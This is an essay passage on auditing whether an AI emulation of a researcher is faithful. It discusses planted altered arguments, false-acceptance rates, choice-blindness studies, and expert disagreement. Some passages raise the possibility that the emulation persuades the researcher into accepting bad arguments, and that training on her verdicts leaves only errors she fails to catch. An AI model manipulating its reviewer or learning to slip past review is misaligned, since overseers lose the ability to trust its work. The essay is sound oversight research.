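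Two people can roughly estimate how many errors they have missed without planting any. The 1977 report describes a version of Mills's method based on how biologists count wild animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one colleague finds 20 errors, another finds 25, and 6 errors are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 25 / 6, or about 83. Together they have found 39, so about 44 are missing. But if both tend to find the same easy errors, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Adding AI checkers could help, though models trained on data similar to the emulation's may miss the same errors.

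#### Problems the researcher has already solved

Unfaithful answers are easier to identify when the researcher has already answered the same questions in private. Suppose she has worked through twenty problems without publishing her solutions, and the emulation has never had access to her notes. Before anyone asks the emulation about them, she writes down her conclusions, her main reasons and the alternatives she rejected, and gives the record to someone outside the project. The emulation then answers the same questions, and two colleagues compare its answers with her record.

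An answer that differs from hers may still be faithful, because she might accept another argument for the same conclusion, or even a better conclusion. The colleagues should count an answer as unfaithful only if it relies on something she considered and rejected, and should mark as unresolved any argument she never considered. They should also check her solutions, since the specialists who supplied the unpublished physics problems made some subtle mistakes.

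This estimates the emulation's faithfulness without depending on whether she notices errors in a review. If 12 of the 20 answers are faithful, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% interval from 39% to 78%. If her verdicts on similar questions imply that nearly all the emulation's answers are faithful, the transfer assumption is probably wrong. Twenty problems are too few to reveal a smaller discrepancy.

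She can also review these answers, but knowing her own solution will make the errors easier to catch than in ordinary work. Using old notes she has largely forgotten reduces this advantage, though she may have changed her mind since writing them.

The problems she has solved also mostly concern subjects she knows. To check the emulation's work on liability law, she would have to work out her own answers to some liability questions before reading its answers. Ten questions, at an afternoon each, would fill her afternoons for two working weeks, but they would test the emulation on the kind of subject where her approval is hardest to interpret.

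#### Matching the difficulty

If the altered items are easier to notice than the confirmed errors, the preparer can replace some of the alterations. The preparer can compare the two sets by counting how many colleagues notice each error, as in the grading before the review. If about half notice a typical confirmed error, an alteration that nine in ten notice is too easy. Matching only the subject isn't enough, since Mahmud's planted faults were in the same circuits as the real ones and the reviewers still caught more of the planted ones.

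But the researcher may struggle to notice an error that her colleagues spot easily. A colleague may immediately object to treating a company as a single decision-maker, while she misses the problem every time. The preparer also can't match the difficulty of the planted alterations to that of errors nobody has found.

### Reporting a range of rates

Since none of these remedies covers every undiscovered error, builders still need to publish the table of assumed rates. The evidence gives little help in choosing those rates. Mahmud's reviewers missed real faults about three times as often as planted ones, but they missed very few of either kind, and a ratio between such small rates may not hold for larger ones. Tripling a false-acceptance rate of 25% gives 75%, whereas tripling the odds of acceptance, from 1:3 to 1:1, raises the rate only to 50%.

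A reasonable range might run from a little below the measured rate to two or three times as high, and the builders should choose it before they see any verdicts. They can also calculate the rate at which their decision would change. If they need at least 80% of the approved items to be faithful, the worked example meets that requirement as long as the researcher accepts fewer than about 49% of the emulation's own errors. Anyone who thinks she accepts more than that shouldn't rely on her approvals for this purpose.

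## What acceptance shows about endorsement of the emulated work

Even if the researcher catches nearly all the altered items and would catch the emulation's own errors just as well, it is unclear what she has agreed to when she accepts a page about liability law. A comment on *Project MIRI as a Service* suggested that the researcher rate how good a substitute the emulation is for her, but this rating would be ambiguous too. A high rating could mean that the emulation writes what she would have written, that she agrees with what it writes, or that what it writes is true.

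### Three questions that one "yes" can blur

Would the researcher have produced this argument? Would she endorse it after adequate reflection? Is it correct? The answers can differ, as in these four arguments that her emulation might write:

| Emulated argument | Would she have produced it? | Would she endorse it after reflection? | Is it correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large enough fine will make any developer careful. | Yes, because she habitually treats a company as a single decision-maker | No, because she would think of the managers who gain from an early release and never pay the fine | No |
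| Developers should have to insure against the worst accidents. | No, because she has never thought about liability | Yes | Suppose it is |
| Models can't recognize a certain deception test, because a respected experiment found that they can't. | Yes | Yes, because nothing she could read would make her doubt the experiment | No, because the experimenters mislabeled their data |
| Her main research plan will take too long to be useful. | No | No, however long she thinks about it | Suppose it is |

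An item is faithful if the answer to the endorsement question is yes. By that definition, the insurance argument and the argument about the experiment are faithful, although the one about the experiment is wrong. The argument about fines isn't faithful.

Other tests of emulations measure how well a model matches what a person would produce. *MirrorMind* (2025) describes a benchmark built from the publications of 200 scientists, in which a model is given a scientist's recent papers and has to pick the scientist's next paper from ten summaries. A model could do this well and still write arguments that the scientist would reject. It would also lose a point for picking a paper that the scientist would have been glad to write. Conversely, Dennett told Vice that he would sign on to a few of the machine's answers, but his endorsement doesn't show that he would have come up with them.

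The researcher's approval is some evidence that the work is correct, since she is an expert and the invalid altered items test whether she notices bad reasoning. The strength of that evidence depends on the subject. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that people have a good record of evaluating ordinary empirical science, but that conceptual work is harder to evaluate because the main way to check it is for humans to think about it.

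Experts often disagree about the same work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, others who had scored the same pair agreed only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If one proposal in each pair was better, someone was wrong in every disagreement, so the researchers must have been wrong in nearly a quarter of their judgments on average. Perhaps neither proposal was better in many pairs. Either way, a single researcher's approval of such work is weak evidence that it is right.

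### The argument from acceptance to fidelity

Builders who rely on the audit are making roughly this argument:

1. The researcher rejects most of the altered items.
2. The emulation's infidelities are about as noticeable to her as the alterations.
3. An emulated item is faithful if she would endorse it after adequate reflection.
4. So the emulated items she accepts are probably faithful.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because it also depends on how much of the emulation's work is faithful. Suppose the researcher accepts 25% of unfaithful items and 90% of faithful ones. Then most of the accepted items are faithful only if at least 22% of everything the emulation wrote is faithful (0.25 / (0.25 + 0.90)).

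A researcher who rejects most of the altered items might not be judging them well. If she rejects anything that departs from what she has published, she will reject every valid argument for a view she has argued against. Her own items wouldn't expose this habit, because they match what she has published. She would also reject new arguments that she would have come to endorse. The best reply is that the habit makes her approve too little, which is a reason to distrust her rejections more than her approvals.

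The transfer assumption is that the emulation's own errors are about as noticeable as the planted ones. This becomes less plausible if the builders train the emulation on the researcher's verdicts. Suppose the emulation makes 50 obvious errors, of which she catches 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which she catches 10%. She accepts half of the 100. If retraining removes exactly the errors she caught, 5 obvious and 45 subtle ones remain, and she would accept 82% of them. The emulation then has half as many errors, but her approval is a much worse guide to which items contain them. Builders can keep the audit's verdicts out of the training data and measure her acceptance of confirmed errors again for each version. That would help, but it can't cover errors that nobody has found.

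Whether considered endorsement is the right standard depends on what the builders want. If they want work that the researcher would stand behind after reflection, it doesn't matter that someone else could have written it. If they want the particular insight that makes her worth emulating, endorsement is too weak a standard, because she would also endorse thousands of arguments by people who are not emulations of her. The builders would then need to know whether she accepts the emulation's work more readily than a colleague's.

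The standard is also vague, since nobody can say exactly how much reflection is adequate. Builders can make it more definite by deciding beforehand that it means, say, a day with the relevant sources and a colleague who disagrees. They can't spend a day on every item, but they could do so for a random sample of ten accepted items and count how many the researcher still approves.

### Reading the four outcomes

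A low false-acceptance rate shows that the researcher is vigilant about the kinds of items she was tested on, but not whether the emulation is good. Suppose she accepts only 1 of 24 altered items, a rate of 4%. The emulation is probably good if she also accepts 32 of the 36 emulated items, and probably bad if she accepts 4. A low rate on invalid arguments about deception tests also doesn't show that she would notice a valid argument about liability that conflicts with her deeper commitments.

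A high false-acceptance rate makes the researcher's approvals weaker evidence that the emulated work is faithful, but it doesn't show that the emulation is wrong. Suppose she accepts 20 of the 24 altered items and 90% of faithful ones. If an emulated item starts with an even chance of being faithful, her approval raises that chance only to 52%. With a false-acceptance rate of 25%, her approval would raise it to 78%. The builders should look for evidence that doesn't depend on her noticing errors, such as the emulation's answers to problems she has already solved in private.

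She may reject emulated work because of its source label. In the earlier example, she accepted all 8 of her own arguments that were labeled as hers but only 5 of the 8 that were labeled as the emulation's. If the builders had labeled all the emulation's work truthfully, they would have blamed the emulation for rejections like those. The syllogism experiments may show the same effect, though disagreement with the conclusion could also explain them. Removing the labels doesn't fully solve this, because she may guess the source. Asking her afterwards to guess won't show whether a guess affected her verdict, since she may attribute an argument to the emulation because she disliked it.

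The result is hardest to interpret when she rejects her own items. She may have changed her mind or be reading more critically than when she wrote them. She may also be rejecting something she still believes because it was presented to her in an odd way. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) had 80 people choose between pairs of faces by dragging a cursor to the hidden face they preferred. In some trials, the software forced the cursor to the other side, then showed the preferred face there. Participants said they preferred the other face in 59% of these trials, compared with 1.6% of those without interference, and were very confident. When they saw the same pairs again, they were less likely to choose the face they had originally preferred.

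A diverted cursor differs greatly from a rewritten paragraph, so this result is weak evidence of how often a researcher would make the same mistake. It does show that people can confidently reject something without having changed their minds or examined it more closely. Suppose the researcher rejects 6 of her own 24 items. Documents show that she had changed her mind about 2, and the checkers confirm that she has found a real fault in another. She was right to reject those three, so her false-rejection rate is 14% (3 of 21) rather than 25%. The builders should also look for that fault in the emulation's work, since the emulation learned from the same paper.

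### Whether the review reveals an endorsement or creates it

All of this assumes that the researcher has a view and that the review reveals it. Some people who study choice blindness doubt that attitudes work this way.

Strandberg favors self-perception theory, which holds that people partly infer their own attitudes from what they have done, much as an observer would. If they only weakly remember having an opinion, a mark on a questionnaire is good evidence of what it must have been. In one experiment, a participant marked 93% agreement with reinstating a tax on the rich. After the software changed this to 15%, she explained that people who earn more have often studied hard and invested a lot, and shouldn't be punished for it. Her explanation made sense, and nobody who heard only that would have suspected she had just supported the tax.

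Johansson, Hall and Gärdenfors (2011) argue in *Choice blindness and the non-unitary nature of the mind* that someone who tricks themselves into believing they have a preference may end up really having it. In Social Science Space's *Petter Johansson on Choice Blindness* (2023), Johansson adds that people dislike being told what is right but tend to keep believing what they tell themselves. Wu applies the same idea to people who rate AI text, arguing that their preferences depend partly on how they are asked.

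If they are right, a researcher who reads the insurance page, writes two sentences in its favor and ticks "this is my view" may be forming the view as she writes. Her answer would then be sincere and even true, but it wouldn't show that the emulation had predicted anything about her.

The opposing view is that people mostly know what they chose but don't always say so. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* estimates that participants in its two experiments had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they let pass. The rate differed greatly between photographs and faces, and the figure for faces probably includes some lucky guesses, since more than a third of the pairs participants picked out as swapped hadn't been. Still, Wu's data give this view some support. About 40% of Wu's participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people who had objected to none of them described the manipulation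 afterwards.

A philosophical version of this view appears in *How choice blindness vindicates wholeheartedness*, which borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that a person is wholehearted about something when they stand behind it without reservation. The paper suggests that people would accept swaps only where they were less than wholehearted. This fits a study cited in *Restoring sight*, in which people noticed nearly all the changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. It fits less well with the clipboard survey, in which people missed almost a third of the reversals of statements they had rated at the very end of the scale.

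A defender of the theory could correctly reply that an extreme rating doesn't prove wholeheartedness. But the defender then needs another way to identify wholehearted attitudes in advance, because otherwise the theory could be made to fit any result. Asking people how certain they are won't work, given Strandberg's results.

The two sides are closer than they appear. Strandberg accepts that some attitudes are strong and stable, and says that nobody could turn the pope into an atheist by switching his answers on a questionnaire. The researcher has defended her opinion of deception tests for ten years, so it is probably stable, but she may have formed her opinion of compulsory insurance only while reading the page in front of her.

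A researcher might approve an altered argument because she noticed the change and kept quiet, or because the review itself created her opinion. The difference often doesn't matter for interpreting her approvals. As Wu points out about ratings of AI text, someone who notices a swap and says nothing gives the same wrong answer as someone who never noticed. The difference matters more for deciding what to fix. If she notices faults and keeps quiet, the builders should make objecting easier. If the review creates her opinions, an easier form won't help, and the builders need a record of what she thought before she read any of the emulated work.

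They can also test whether the review is creating her opinions. For each of 20 questions she has never considered, someone writes an argument for the opposite of the emulation's conclusion that is about as good as the emulation's own. She sees one of the two arguments for each question, chosen at random so that she sees 10 of each kind. If she accepts 8 of the emulation's arguments and 7 of the opposing ones, she is mostly agreeing with whatever she reads. If she accepts 8 and 2, the emulation's conclusions match a leaning she already had, even if she had never put it into words. A smaller gap would be hard to distinguish from chance, and the result is reliable only if the opposing arguments are as good as the emulation's.

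### Being persuaded by one's own emulation

johnswentworth argues that the emulation's most useful work goes well beyond what the researcher has already written. On a new problem, she may have no settled view for the emulation to reproduce. If its argument convinces her, it has changed her view or given her one.

A researcher can still endorse a view that she adopted because of the emulation's argument. Researchers adopt views because somebody showed them a good argument, and we usually count those views as their own. She also applies her own standards when she decides that the argument is good. Excluding every view she got from the emulation would exclude most of what makes it useful.

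A skilled stranger could have persuaded the researcher too, and an emulation may be unusually good at persuading her because it has learned which examples she likes and which objections worry her. It could use this to make a bad argument look like something she was about to think of herself. She might also have found the opposite conclusion just as convincing if she had read the argument for it first. In that case, "what she would endorse after adequate reflection" may have no single answer. The item is then neither faithful nor unfaithful, and the emulation's builders should report their estimates with and without such items.

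I think the sensible answer depends on what the approval is for.

If the builders want to publish a page under the researcher's name, she only needs to believe it now and still believe it after hearing the best case against it. But before they let the emulation answer the next question without her, they need to know whether it reaches the conclusions she would have reached alone. Suppose she accepts 30 pages on liability. She would have reached the same conclusion herself in 18 of them, and was persuaded by the other 12. She can reasonably stand behind all 30. But if the emulation answers a similar question and she never reads the page, it can't persuade her, so its conclusion would probably match hers at most about 60% of the time.

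### What could strengthen an approval

The researcher can most simply separate agreement from persuasion by writing down her own answer before she reads the emulation's. Wu similarly recommends that people who rate AI text state their criteria before they choose. For each question, the researcher could spend ten minutes writing down her conclusion, her main reason and what would change her mind. If she wrote that developers should have to insure and then accepts the insurance page, the emulation has matched her view, but if she wrote that courts should cap damages, either it has persuaded her or she has stopped paying attention.

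The researcher should record her reasons as well as her conclusion, since two people can support insurance for incompatible reasons. Even then, ten minutes of thought may not produce her considered view, and writing an answer may create an opinion she didn't have before. She may also become attached to her answer and reject a better argument, which would raise her false-rejection rate. The builders should therefore have her write answers to only some of the questions, and compare how often she accepts the emulation's work on those questions and on the rest.

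Repeating the review after a delay shows whether the researcher's verdicts are stable. If she accepts 27 emulated items and, a month later, accepts only 20 of them again, her approvals of the other 7 are weak evidence that she endorses them. Requiring two acceptances also removes some careless ones. With a false-acceptance rate of 25%, she would accept an altered item twice about 6% of the time if the two verdicts were independent, and 25% of the time if she missed the same faults in both reviews. The true figure is probably somewhere between, because a second reading helps with faults she missed through inattention but not with those she can't recognize.

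When the researcher approves the same altered argument twice, the first approval may also have caused the second. In the political experiments, people who had accepted an altered answer still leaned towards it a week later, and Strandberg reports that those who had explained it briefly shifted as much as those who had explained it at length. So writing even two sentences on the response form might make her more consistent. To measure how often she accepts the same altered item twice, the builders would also have to postpone the debriefing, which gives the altered arguments longer to influence her. Debriefing her on time and putting new altered items in the second review is safer, but then the builders can't tell whether she repeats her mistakes.

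Defending the argument against a critic comes closest to the reflection that faithfulness requires. A critic can raise an objection the researcher would never have thought of, whereas a second reading may only repeat the first. The evidence from TASTE is mixed. Researchers scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement with researchers outside the pair fell from 53% to 49% overall. Among judgments researchers were highly confident in, it rose from 59% to 68%, but that rise could easily be chance, since there were only 76 comparisons before the discussions and 65 after.

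In the recorded discussions, Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one of them not knowing about earlier work. A critic can probably clear up both quickly. They attributed another 23% to different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% to the researchers weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. An hour of debate may not settle those disagreements, and if the researcher gives way on them, she may be abandoning her own view for the critic's.

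A second person doesn't automatically supply criticism either. According to Social Science Space, Johansson and Hall also asked pairs of people to choose a flatmate together, and after a swap, the pairs jointly made up reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The critic therefore needs to argue against each item without knowing which ones are altered. Otherwise, defending an altered argument to a sympathetic colleague could fix it more firmly in the researcher's mind.

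The builders can measure whether the critic helps by including both altered arguments and the researcher's own in the discussions. Suppose she initially accepts 6 of 24 altered arguments and 22 of 24 of her own. After the critic challenges all of them, she still accepts 2 of the altered arguments and 19 of her own. Her acceptance rate for her own arguments has risen from less than 4 times the rate for altered ones to more than 9 times, so each remaining approval is better evidence. But she has also given up three arguments that may really be hers. The discussions would also take a lot of time. The researchers in TASTE had an hour for every 15 proposals, and at that pace 96 items would take more than six hours.

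An argument that survives a good critic can still be wrong, because the critic and the researcher may trust the same mistaken experiment. When a claim can be tested, testing it is better than discussing it again. If the emulation argues that models can't recognize a certain deception test, somebody can rerun the test with correctly labeled data. Nobody can check the insurance page that way before a law exists, so even the researcher's careful approval must be weighed alongside the opinions of people who know liability law.
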